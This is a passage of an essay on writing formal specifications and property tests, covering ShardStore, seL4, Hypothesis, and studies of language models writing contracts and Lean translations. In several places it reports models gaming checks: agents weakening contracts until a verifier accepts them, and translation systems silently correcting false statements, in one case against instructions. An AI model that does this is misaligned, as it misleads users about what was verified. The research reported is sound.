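In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) wrote a reference model for each component of ShardStore, the Rust program that stores customers' data on the disks of an S3 machine. A reference model is a much simpler program that should give the same answers as the component. For example, ShardStore's index, which records where each piece of data is stored, is a complex structure spread over memory and disk, but its model is an ordinary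 table of keys and values. The models total 450 lines, about 1 percent of ShardStore's 44,048.

The engineers then used property-based testing, in which tools ran the same random sequences of operations on the code and the model and compared the resulting data. This comparison is too strict for crashes, because a real disk can lose its last few writes and a simple table never does. So the engineers extended the models to define which recent changes a crash may destroy. They could accept some loss because S3 keeps copies on several machines. For overlapping operations, they wrote separate models and used model checkers to try different interleavings.

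These checks stopped 16 issues before they reached customers, most of which could have lost or corrupted data. One resembled the shop's double sale. A background task wrote a new piece of the index to a region of the disk. Before it recorded the piece's location, a second task that was clearing the region found nothing pointing to the piece and discarded it. The first task then recorded the location, which no longer held any data. The engineers fixed the fault by locking the region until the first task had finished.

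Two of the 16 issues were mistakes in the 450 lines of reference models, and the other 14 were in 44,048 lines of code. Line for line, the specification was no easier to get right than the code, though the numbers are too small to say more than that. But 450 lines are much quicker to review, and comparing them with the code exposed faults in both. These results partly support the relocation argument, since specifications do contain mistakes, but they don't support the claim that specifications are as hard to get right as the program.

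Two experts worked on the project full time for nine months and a third joined them for three, a total of 21 person-months. The specification and checks, including the test code, came to 8,872 lines, a fifth the size of the implementation. Full verification of comparable systems has taken three to ten times as much proof as code, which for ShardStore would mean roughly 130,000 to 440,000 lines of proof.

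The larger burden in the long run is keeping a specification up to date. AWS notes in its post on the ShardStore project that specifications are often large and complex and need experts to write them. Bornholt and colleagues first wrote their models in specialised languages, but switched to Rust after discussing maintenance with ShardStore's engineers, who had no experience with formal methods. The engineers could then update the models themselves. They had to, because their ordinary tests used the same models. Eventually, the engineers were the last to edit 18 percent of the lines in the test code.

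The checks missed one bug because every test used a very large cache, so the code for data missing from the cache hardly ever ran. A human reviewer found the bug. The team used other methods for performance and availability, and had no effective way to check crashes during overlapping operations. It was also still working on the parts that parse messages, route requests and apply business rules. Of these, business rules, such as the shop's discounts, are the hardest to describe with a short model.

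### A full functional specification

The best-known full specification of a working system is that of seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel decides which program runs and which memory it may use, so a fault there can undermine every program on the machine. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved the kernel's 8,700 lines of C correct against a specification of 4,900 lines. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

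The specification was more than half as long as the code, which seems to support the relocation argument, but it took only about four person-months to write, roughly a sixth of the time spent on the kernel. That figure understates the effort, because the team had a prototype of the kernel to work from and later changed the specification about 300 times during the first stage of the proof. About half of those changes involved bugs in the algorithms or the design. Getting the specification right took far longer than writing it, and much of the checking came from trying to prove something about it.

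In return, the proof guarantees that the C code never does anything the specification rules out, provided that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of unverified assembly code behave as the team assumed. Such assumptions can fail. For example, kirancodes found a buffer overflow in the software underneath a verified compression library.

Even a full specification leaves some intent out. The seL4 specification allowed the kernel to pick any program that was ready to run next, or none. A kernel that always favoured the same program would have met it, though few users would accept that. The specification also didn't directly state whether one program can read or alter another's data, which is what many users care about most. The team later proved that a kernel meeting the specification can prevent this if the system is set up correctly. So a full specification still benefits from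 a few short rules that people can compare with what they want.

Language models may make such proofs much easier to write, as Kleppmann expects. The 180 million lines that Claude wrote in a few weeks can't be compared directly with seL4's 200,000, though, because Claude's lines prove much weaker properties. Even if proofs took no work, they would not close the gaps in a specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, a *New York Times* article on startups that verify software with AI, points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

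### Combining the levels

Different parts of a system can be specified at different levels. Bornholt and colleagues used reference models for storing data, but for the code that reads data back from disk they proved only that no sequence of bytes, up to a size limit, can crash it. The shop could also mix levels. Ruling out crashes requires no decisions from the owner, so it makes sense wherever a tool can do it with little effort. The rule about shipping more than the shop has received is worth adding because the owner can state it in one sentence. A model is worth the effort for the checkout, where orders overlap, but not for the discounts, where nothing happens at the same time and a model would repeat the table. A full specification makes sense for parts that are short to describe and rarely change, and where mistakes would be very damaging.

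| What to specify | Cost in the examples | Guarantee | Intent that stays uncaptured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash or memory error | A few weeks for 239 entry points, with Claude writing the proofs | No such failure on any input under 64 MB, in the modelled environment | Nearly everything about what the program is for |
| Rules the program must never break | A sentence for the rule; four person-weeks for Category Labs' proof | The modelled design never breaks the rule | Whatever the rules omit, including whether the program does anything useful |
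| A design model in TLA+ | Two to three weeks for an engineer to learn | No violation in the configurations the tool explored | Performance, and anything the model leaves out; the code may also depart from the design |
| Reference models beside the code | 21 person-months for ShardStore, then upkeep by its engineers | None, though the checks stopped 16 issues | Performance, availability and most business rules |
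| Full functional specification | About 20 person-years of proof for seL4 | The C code does only what the specification allows, if the assumptions hold | Which program runs next, and whatever else the specification leaves open |

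## Writing properties and testing code against them

Property-based testing, which Amazon's engineers used to compare ShardStore with its reference models, also works for a single function. The programmer writes a property in ordinary code, and a tool generates the inputs. Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented QuickCheck, a tool of about 300 lines that did this for Haskell, a functional programming language. Hypothesis is a similar library for Python.

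### From a property to a small counterexample

Suppose a language model has written a function `my_sort` that should sort a list of numbers. This Hypothesis test checks that the output is in order:

```
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_ordered(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
```

The first line describes the inputs, which are lists of whole numbers. The last line is the property that no number is greater than the one after it. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, according to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026).

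When an input breaks the property, Hypothesis shrinks it by looking for a smaller input that still fails. If `my_sort` drops repeated numbers, a test that the output is as long as the input fails on [17, -4, 0, 17, 256]. The test still fails without the 256, the 0 and the -4, but it passes if either 17 is removed, so the list shrinks to [17, 17]. The test also fails when both 17s are replaced with 0, so the programmer sees only [0, 0]. Small examples can mislead, though, because the programmer can't tell from [0, 0] alone whether the function mishandles repeats or zeros.

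Many functions accept only certain inputs, and for these the generator of test inputs matters as much as the property. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. QuickCheck drew random lists and discarded those that weren't in order. All 100 remaining tests passed, but 81 of them used a list with at most one number, because short random lists are much more likely to be in order. Only the other 19 could have exposed a function that fails on longer lists. Claessen and Hughes warn that such results can give a false sense of security, and they recommend writing a generator that produces only ordered lists.

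### Four kinds of property

A round-trip property requires that doing something and then undoing it gives back the original. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes a function in a library for Amazon's cloud that splits a table of keys and values into chunks. Joining the chunks should restore the table, but the function kept returning the first chunk. The maintainers merged a fix.

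An invariant is a condition that every output must meet. The same agent tested a function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. The function draws random numbers from a distribution without negative values, but rounding errors sometimes made the result negative.

A property can also require the program to agree with a simple model, as in ShardStore. Naziri and colleagues ran an agent on cronie, a Unix program that runs jobs at set times. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the rules in cronie's manual and compared the model's times with those cronie listed. For a job that should run on every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday.

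The remaining kind of property relates two runs of the same program, which helps when nobody knows the right answer for a single run. A language model server has no single correct response to a prompt, but the response shouldn't depend on which other prompts it is processing. The agent checked this by sending the same prompt in different batches. The shop's rule that a member never pays more than a non-member for the same basket also relates two runs.

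Each of the four kinds of property can hold for a faulty program. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged satisfy the round-trip property, and a random number generator that always returns 1 never returns a negative number. A faulty program agrees with its model if the model contains the same mistake. If the shop charges everyone nothing, members never pay more than non-members.

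### Three properties of sorting

Several properties together can rule out much more than any one of them. Four faulty sorting functions illustrate this on the input [3, 1, 3, 2], which should produce [1, 2, 3, 3]. "Same elements" here means that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input.

| Faulty version | Output | Ordered | Same length | Same elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the empty list | [] | Passes | Fails | Fails |
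| Returns the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3, 2] | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Drops repeats | [1, 2, 3] | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Repeats the first element | [3, 3, 3, 3] | Passes | Passes | Fails |

"Ordered" is probably the first property that comes to mind, but it catches only one of the four faults. The three properties together catch every fault, including any not in the table, because only one ordered list contains the same numbers as the input, each appearing as many times. They therefore fully specify sorting numbers. The length property is redundant, since lists with the same elements have the same length, but it is easy to write and hard to get wrong.

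"Same elements" is easier to get wrong. The prompt that Maaz and colleagues gave their agent lists `set(sort(x)) == set(x)` as an example of a good invariant. In Python, `set` discards repeats, so a function that drops repeats satisfies this version. Even together with the other two properties, it accepts [1, 2, 2, 3] as the sorted form of [3, 1, 3, 2]. A version that counts the repeats is only slightly longer:

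`assert all(ys.count(x) == xs.count(x) for x in xs + ys)`

Sorting is as favourable to specifications as factoring was, since the properties stay this short however complicated the algorithm is.

### Rare faults

A correct property catches a fault only if the tool happens to generate an input that triggers it. If a share p of the generated inputs triggers the fault, the chance that n tests find it is

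1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the generator draws lists of five numbers between 1 and 10,000, all equally likely. A list has ten pairs of numbers, and each pair matches once in 10,000 draws, so about one list in 1,000 contains a repeat. A sorting function that drops repeats is wrong only on those lists. With 100 tests, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. With 3,000 tests it is about 95 percent. A different range of numbers changes the odds completely:

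| Numbers drawn from | Lists with a repeat | Caught by 100 tests | Caught by 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 70% | Practically always | Practically always |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 3% |

Narrowing the range therefore helps far more than running more tests, but the programmer has to suspect that repeats matter. Claessen and Hughes did the same when testing a unifier, a function that tries to make two formulas identical by filling in their variables. They drew names from a small set to give two random formulas a good chance of matching.

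The odds that a test finds a fault depend on the generator, not on what users will do. Many of the shop's customers order twice, so a fault that the tests almost always miss could appear on the first day.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) measured how quickly property tests catch small faults that researchers deliberately insert into code. Of the faults the tests caught, they caught 76 percent within the first 20 inputs. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 has only a 2 percent chance of showing up that early, so the tests were mostly catching faults that many inputs trigger. Short test runs can therefore help programmers who have little time, but the result is weak evidence of how well property tests catch rare faults.

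### How much properties catch

Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, held 30 interviews at Jane Street, a trading firm that uses the technique heavily. In 10, developers said property tests had found bugs that other methods missed. In 18, they valued properties for code review, because a property is usually much shorter than the tests it replaces. But in 16, they said writing specifications slowed them down, and one developer thought the most common failure was not knowing which properties to test. Nearly all the participants were experienced and liked the technique, and the interviewers do research on it, so newcomers probably find it harder.

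Claessen and Hughes report that the errors they found were divided roughly equally among the program, the specification and the code that generated inputs. This directly supports the argument that formal specifications only move the difficulty. For the unifier, QuickCheck found no mistakes in the program but some in the specification, which had taken perhaps more work to write than the program. The program was unusually easy for them because they had written unifiers many times before.

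They still thought the mistakes in the specification were worth finding, because each revealed a misunderstanding of what the program does. For example, they had assumed that applying a set of replacements twice always gives the same result as applying it once, but QuickCheck showed that this is false when the replacements are circular. They might have kept that assumption if they had written only the program.

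Seeded faults allow a comparison of property tests with unit tests, which check single examples. *Teralizer* (2025), a study of how to turn unit tests into property tests, gives a simple case. Changing the condition x ≥ 0 to x = 0 in an absolute-value function makes it return negative results for positive numbers. A unit test that checks only 0 still passes, but a property test that also tries positive numbers fails.

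Ravi and Coblenz found a large difference of this kind in 40 Python projects. According to *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), each property test caught about 50 times as many seeded faults as the average unit test, even after allowing for how much code each test runs. However, *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examined 366 seeded faults in four modules and found only three that the property tests caught and the existing hand-written tests missed.

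The two results are compatible because one property test can replace many unit tests and still add almost nothing to a thorough set of them. Property tests are therefore most valuable where few tests exist, which is often the case when someone has just received a program from a language model.

Ravi and Coblenz also found that property tests were over 19 times as effective as other kinds when they looked for exceptions, checked types or checked that something belongs to a collection. These properties are among the easiest to write, but the result doesn't show that they are enough. The study measured how well tests catch seeded faults, which are slips in otherwise correct code. A program that correctly carries out a wrong reading of a request can pass all of these tests.

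### Properties that agents write

Language models can also write the properties. In an early attempt, *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), models wrote tests from the documentation of 40 Python functions. Maaz and colleagues report that only 41 percent of the best model's tests ran without error and passed on the library, and that they covered at most 21 percent of the documented properties.

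Maaz and colleagues instead used an agent that could read the code, run its tests and revise them. On 100 Python packages it produced 984 bug reports, at about $5.56 each. A year later, Naziri and colleagues ran the agent with a newer model on ten programs, including databases and compilers. How many reports are valid depends greatly on how much sorting has already happened:

| Study | What people judged | Result |
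|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 reports, drawn at random from the 80% that a model scored highest | 56% valid; 32% valid and worth reporting |
| Maaz and colleagues | The 21 reports with the top score | 86% valid |
| Naziri and colleagues | 30 test failures, before any sorting | 30% valid |
| Naziri and colleagues | 180 reports, after a model had sorted them and the researchers had read them | 61% confirmed, 2% rejected, 38% pending |

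The researchers judged the first three groups, and the two who judged the 50 reports often disagreed before settling on a verdict. The programs' maintainers judged the last group, so that result is the most convincing. Of the 109 confirmed bugs, 65 were new and other people had independently reported the remaining 44. Based on these figures, anyone who runs such an agent without reading its reports carefully should probably expect many false alarms.

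Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes or similar failures. The rest concerned wrong results, which the agent recognised mostly by relying on people's descriptions of what the code should do. In a sample of its tests, 78 percent of the properties were stated in documentation. So the agent did something useful by making written intent checkable, but it did not have to find out what an undecided user wants. When it had to guess, it could be wrong. For example, it expected LookupDict, a class in a popular Python library, to behave like a Python dictionary because of its name and inheritance, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that this was not the intention.

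Shukla and colleagues compared two ways of writing properties for 25 applications that coding agents had built from requirements documents. One agent started from the requirements document and then read the code, and the other read only the code. Both agents found 70 of the 169 candidate bugs, the agent with the document found another 56, and the agent without it found another 43. The agent with the document mostly found broken workflows and wrong calculations, while the other mostly found badly handled inputs. A language model decided what counted as a bug, so the totals are uncertain, but the difference in kind is plausible because requirements documents describe what people want to do with an application, and most don't mention inputs such as malformed dates.

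A high share of properties that hold is not necessarily a good sign. *PROGRESS* (2026) reports that 816 of 880 generated properties, or 93 percent, held on the existing Java code. The study discarded the other 64 as false alarms. That assumes the existing code is right, so a property that had found a real bug would have been discarded too. A vacuous property would have counted as a success.

Some intent is hard to test even when the documentation states it clearly. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but the program never reports how it read a line. Cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, so the agent wrote 1,000 and added the line in question. An error would show that cronie had read the line as a setting. Few people would think of that test, and many programs allow no equivalent.

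### Easy properties and misread requests

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that developers "rarely go out of their way to write subtle specifications" and instead notice an obvious property, then decide to test it. In 17 of the interviews, developers had compared their code with a reference implementation, usually because one already existed. In 11 they had used round trips, and in seven they had only tried to make the program crash. Developers in 11 interviews admitted that they hadn't thought as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective.

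The obvious properties may not separate the readings of an ambiguous request. For "remove duplicates from a list", most programmers could quickly write down these four:

- The output is no longer than the input.
- Every number in the output occurs in the input.
- No number occurs twice in the output.
- Running the function again on its own output changes nothing.

For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the outputs [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4] both satisfy all four properties. The properties rule out many faulty programs but don't correct the misunderstanding, and a user who sees four passing tests may become more confident.

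Properties based on the list's purpose do better. The shopkeeper who wants a mailing list might write, without having thought of the other reading, that every customer who ordered is on it, which rejects [1, 3, 4]. The one looking for one-time customers might write that nobody on the list ordered twice, which rejects [1, 2, 3, 4]. Either property takes one line of code, and the tests will catch the wrong program as soon as the generator produces a list with a repeat. An agent can supply the four general properties for any function of this kind, but it can't supply the shopkeeper's unless somebody has told it what the list is for.

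## Having a language model write the specification

A shopkeeper who has explained what a list is for doesn't have to write the property, because a language model can translate the explanation into Python or Dafny. Lahiri's research programme, intent formalization, would make this translation a routine step between a user's request and the code. The usefulness of this step depends on how often the translation is faithful and whether anyone notices when it is wrong.

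### From single tests to whole languages

In his article of March 2026, Lahiri orders specifications by how much of a program's behaviour they determine. Tests, such as the one that [1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,3,4], determine the least and take the least effort. Next are contracts that a program checks while it runs, such as the two `assert` lines for the same request. Contracts in a verifier's language cover every input but need a proof. Specifications in domain-specific languages, which are small notations for one kind of task, are complete enough for a tool to generate the program from them. Lahiri suggests starting with specifications that take little effort, at the points where different models, given the same request, would write programs that behave differently.

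He distinguishes this from autoformalization, the translation of a complete text, such as a theorem, into formal logic. A theorem is supposed to contain everything that matters, but a request such as "remove duplicates from a list" leaves some of it out. He also distinguishes it from tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit, which organise a project around requirements in ordinary language that no machine can check.

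According to Lahiri, the bottleneck is finding out whether a specification is the right one. His example is a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two arrays have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but it required only that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that no element occur twice, so a program that always returns the empty list would verify. An automatic check found the fault by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and testing whether the contract rejected them. The contract has the same weakness as the first `assert` line for removing duplicates. The same evaluation found three mislabelled specifications, including this one, and two others with copy-paste errors.

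Lahiri lists seven open problems:

- moving from self-contained functions to real systems, where it is unclear what a postcondition for, say, an event handler would be
- specifying changes, since most programmers alter existing code and a new specification has to fit with the old ones
- choosing the questions that are worth a user's time
- measuring the quality of a specification automatically
- handling quantifiers and recursive definitions, which models write badly and verifiers struggle to evaluate on concrete inputs
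- giving users better ways to examine a specification than approving or rejecting tests
- fitting the work into the places where programmers already are, such as issue trackers and code review

### The early results

Three results that Lahiri cites, all from 2025 or earlier, show that the idea can work on some problems. In the first, Endres and colleagues asked models for postconditions and tested them on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in large Java projects. The postconditions caught about one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, a tool that infers conditions by observing a program as it runs. Daikon can learn only what the program does, so a model that finds a bug Daikon misses has probably used something else, such as the documentation or its general knowledge of what such functions are for.

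The postconditions missed the other seven bugs in eight. The researchers also had a repaired version of each program, so they could tell a postcondition that had caught a bug from one that was wrong. A developer who has only the current version has to work out whether a failing postcondition or the program is at fault.

TiCoder, a system from Lahiri's group, has the user check tests instead. It generates several candidate programs and looks for tests on which they disagree. In Lahiri's example, the request is to find the shared elements of two lists. The user first confirms that [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3], then rejects [2,2] as the output for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. TiCoder drops every candidate that keeps the repeated 2 and saves the approved test for later use.

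In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent when they answered a few yes-or-no questions from TiCoder, and they reported less mental effort. But the study was small, as Lahiri says, and it used benchmark problems, where the right answer to each test was already settled. It did not test what happens when users don't know what they want, or when the program is too large to judge from a few examples.

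The method also depends on the candidates disagreeing, so users with unusual intentions, who most need a question, are the least likely to get one. Suppose only 5 percent of the candidates for "remove duplicates" drop repeated numbers entirely, instead of keeping one copy of each. The chance that ten candidates all take the usual reading is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, and then nothing prompts TiCoder to ask about repeats. With 50 candidates the chance falls to about 8 percent, but TiCoder has to generate and run five times as many programs.

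3DGen, at the far end of Lahiri's range, translates the prose of internet standards into 3D, a domain-specific language for data formats. EverParse then compiles the 3D text into C or Rust code for reading those formats, with a proof that the code is memory-safe and follows the 3D text. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 formats, including DNS and QUIC. Engineers had already debated the intent behind these formats and published it in documents far more careful than most requests. The result shows that a model can formalize such a document, with generated tests to help it correct its drafts. It does not show whether a model could do the same for a shop, where no document exists, or for the many kinds of software that have no suitable domain-specific language. The proof also starts from the 3D text, so if the model misread a standard, EverParse would produce a verified parser for the wrong format.

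### Specifications for contest problems

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, May 2026) gives a more direct measurement. It asked six models to write full contracts in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The models could run the verifier, read its documentation and try their contracts on three sample cases. They had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

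Verus contracts normally can't be run, so the researchers extended a feature that turns them into ordinary Rust code, then judged each contract by running it. A contract had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the test cases came from the site's "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. On average each problem had 158 cases that a contract should accept and 76 that it should reject.

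| Model | Passed every test | Passed every test that called for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The difference between the columns is the share of contracts that accepted every correct example but also at least one incorrect one. For GPT-5.3-Codex it is 19 percentage points, so anyone who tested its contracts only on correct examples would have badly overestimated the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 90 percent of the easiest problems and half of the hardest, but failing on even one easy problem in ten is a lot for a component that nobody else will check.

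Some of the failures look like carelessness. One problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function to compare two rectangles by this value but never used it, so its contract accepted any rectangle that the sticks could form. For one list of sticks, the contract accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a value of about 17.1, although the sticks could also form a square with sides of 1, which gives 16.

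Other failures come from leaving out an assumption. In another problem, the input is n rectangles on a plane, at least n − 1 of which are guaranteed to share a point, and the program has to find such a point. Neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor Gemini 3.1 Pro included this guarantee in its precondition. Their contracts therefore also covered three rectangles stacked with gaps between them, for which no such point exists. A postcondition that requires one would then make the contract impossible for any program to meet. The programmer would see a failed proof and might spend a long time looking for the fault in the code.

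Success rates like these depend heavily on how they are measured. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications for the 164 HumanEval exercises by asking a model to prove in Rocq that each one accepts the correct outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28 percent. But when the researchers wrote all 164 specifications by hand, the best automatic prover managed this proof for only 30.5 percent of them. So the 28 percent score may reflect the difficulty of proving more than the difficulty of writing specifications. Running the contracts, as Agarwal and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

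### A direct test of "as hard as code"

The relocation argument implies that a full specification should be about as hard to get right as the program. Agarwal and colleagues come close to testing this, because they also had GPT-5.3-Codex solve some of the same problems in Python. They restricted the comparison to the 489 problems with exactly one correct output for each input, so that programs could be tested fairly. The model's contract failed on 197 of these. They had Python runs for 187 of those, and the model solved 153, or 82 percent. In most of these cases, then, the model could solve the problem but still wrote a faulty contract.

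This counts only the problems on which the contract had failed, and the researchers give no Python results for the 292 on which it passed. Those results are very unlikely to reverse the finding. The model would have done better on contracts than on Python overall only if it had solved fewer than 139 of those 292 problems in Python, or under 48 percent, whereas it solved 82 percent of the problems where its contract had failed. For this model and these problems, writing a full contract in Verus was harder than writing the program.

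One problem shows how that can happen. It asks the contestant to split all the whole numbers from l to r into pairs, where the two numbers in a pair have no common factor greater than 1. The number of integers is always even. Neighbouring numbers never share such a factor, because it would also have to divide their difference, which is 1. Apart from a line announcing that a solution exists, the program is one loop:

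```
for a in range(l, r, 2):
    print(a, a + 1)
```

The contract can't use this trick because it has to accept every correct pairing. It needs a definition of "no common factor" and a condition that each number appears exactly once. GPT-5.3-Codex's contract required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. Here the program is easier to write than the specification, unlike factoring, which was easy to specify and hard to program.

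So the test supports the argument that full specifications only move the difficulty, but the two tasks differ in ways that favour the code. A contract has to reject invalid inputs, while a contest program can assume its inputs are valid. Models are also trained on far more Python than Verus, and 54 of the model's 245 faulty contracts did not compile. In Brooks's terms, part of the difficulty is accidental, and better tools or training could remove it. The scoring also gave no credit to contracts that captured only part of the intent. The contract that accepts 3 and 6 still rejects 4 and 6, and every pairing that omits a number, so it would catch many wrong programs.

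It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary software. A contest statement gives the limits on the input and defines what counts as correct, so the model needs no further information. Someone who commissions software for a shop leaves much of this out, which suggests that full contracts for ordinary software would be less faithful than these. On the other hand, ordinary programs are often easy to write and rarely need a full contract. A rule such as never shipping more units than the shop has received doesn't require the reasoning that makes contest problems hard. Contest problems are also public, so a model may have seen solutions to them during training, which would inflate its results in Python more than in Verus. Agarwal and colleagues warn that specifications for systems with many files may expose further weaknesses.

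GPT-5.3-Codex wrote contracts for all 581 problems three times. It passed at least once on 439 problems (76 percent), but all three times on only 202 (35 percent). The model can therefore often write a good contract, but not reliably, which matters for either kind of software. A user who could recognise the good contract would gain 18 percentage points by asking three times instead of once. The researchers could recognise it because they had the hidden tests. This strongly supports Lahiri's view that validation is the bottleneck.

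### Statements that compile but mean something else

Most other measurements come from mathematics, where models translate theorems into Lean, a language in which a machine can check statements and proofs. Lean rejects badly formed statements, but it can't check whether a well-formed one means what the mathematician intended. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read the compiler's error messages. The agent produced a statement that compiled for 87.2 percent of 227 statements from university textbooks, but two model judges both accepted the translation as faithful for only 57.7 percent. Human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges had not both accepted. A majority of reviewers found real errors in 54 and considered 13 faithful, so the true share of faithful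 translations is probably around 60 percent.

One error shows that a translation can compile and still be false. The original statement said that if a nonempty set of square matrices contains the products and inverses of its members, it must contain the identity matrix. Lean's library by convention treats the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity.

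Compiler feedback to the agent caused part of the trouble. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. With compiler feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful statements, but the judges rejected 67 of the 149 additional statements that compiled. A model that keeps revising a statement until it compiles may change its meaning. When feedback was available, the judges accepted 83 percent of the statements that took one or two steps and 11.5 percent of those that took 19 to 24, although harder statements probably also take longer. A coding agent that revises a contract until the verifier accepts it is under the same pressure, and weakening the contract is an easy way to get it accepted.

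Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested what translation systems do when the original text is wrong. They took 12,784 correct steps from mathematical arguments, had a model alter each one slightly to make it false, and gave both versions to eight systems. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if a theorem prover proved the translation, the system had corrected the mistake without reporting it. The researchers call this silent correction.

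In their example, a step assumes that 3^x = 5 and contains the number 45, which the researchers replaced with 51. The altered step might claim, for instance, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. This is false, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x, or 45. A system called Kimina correctly treated x as a real number in the original step, but made it a natural number in the false one. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no x satisfies the assumption. Anything follows from an assumption that can't be satisfied, so the false claim becomes provable. A precondition that no input satisfies makes a contract vacuous in the same way.

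All four systems trained specifically for this kind of translation often turned false statements into true ones. Among them, the systems that translated correct steps more reliably also repaired false ones more often, perhaps because training had rewarded provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did this much less, but they were also far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The method gives only a lower bound on how often translations are unfaithful, since a translation can be unfaithful without making a false statement true.

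Silent correction also happens with people's real mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the Lean statement couldn't compile until the system corrected the error. The system did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even where it was wrong.

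A request for software can contain a mistake, even though it usually isn't true or false. The shop's owner wants the discounts in the table and expects a larger order never to cost less than a smaller one, but the two conflict at 100 euros. A model that writes a contract for both might detect that no program can satisfy it and limit the second rule to orders below 100 euros. The code would then pass verification, and the owner would never learn of the conflict. Such a correction helps only if the model tells the user about it, even when the mistake is obvious.

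In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on their textbook statements, without any tools and with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-5.2 accepted 83 percent of the translations from each model, compared with 21 percent of its own. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training, and nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Still, such a large rise suggests that the figures from early 2026 understate what current models can do, at least when the source is a precise text.

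### Models as judges of specifications

If users can't read formal contracts, one remedy is to have a model check them. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 527 of its own contracts, all of which compiled. It approved 310 of the 336 that had passed their tests and 49 of the 191 that had failed. Faulty contracts made up 36 percent of the full set and 14 percent of those it approved, so the model is useful as a filter, but a user who relied on it would still receive some faulty contracts.

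Newer models also have trouble with this. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, asked models to match each part of a mathematical text with the corresponding part of its Lean translation and to mark every mismatch. GPT-6 Astra found all the defects in 34.3 percent of the defective translations, but in only 4.5 percent of those with two or more defects. This implies that it found the defect in about seven in ten of the translations with just one. So when a judge reports one fault in a specification, there may still be others.

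They also removed the surrounding text from some statements, leaving 85 that could reasonably be read in more than one way. The right verdict on these was that there wasn't enough information to decide. The best model gave that verdict for 24 of the 85 (28.2 percent), and often gave a definite one instead. Most requests for software are ambiguous in the same way. The request "remove duplicates from a list" doesn't settle whether a contract that keeps one copy of each number is faithful, so a good judge would ask the user.

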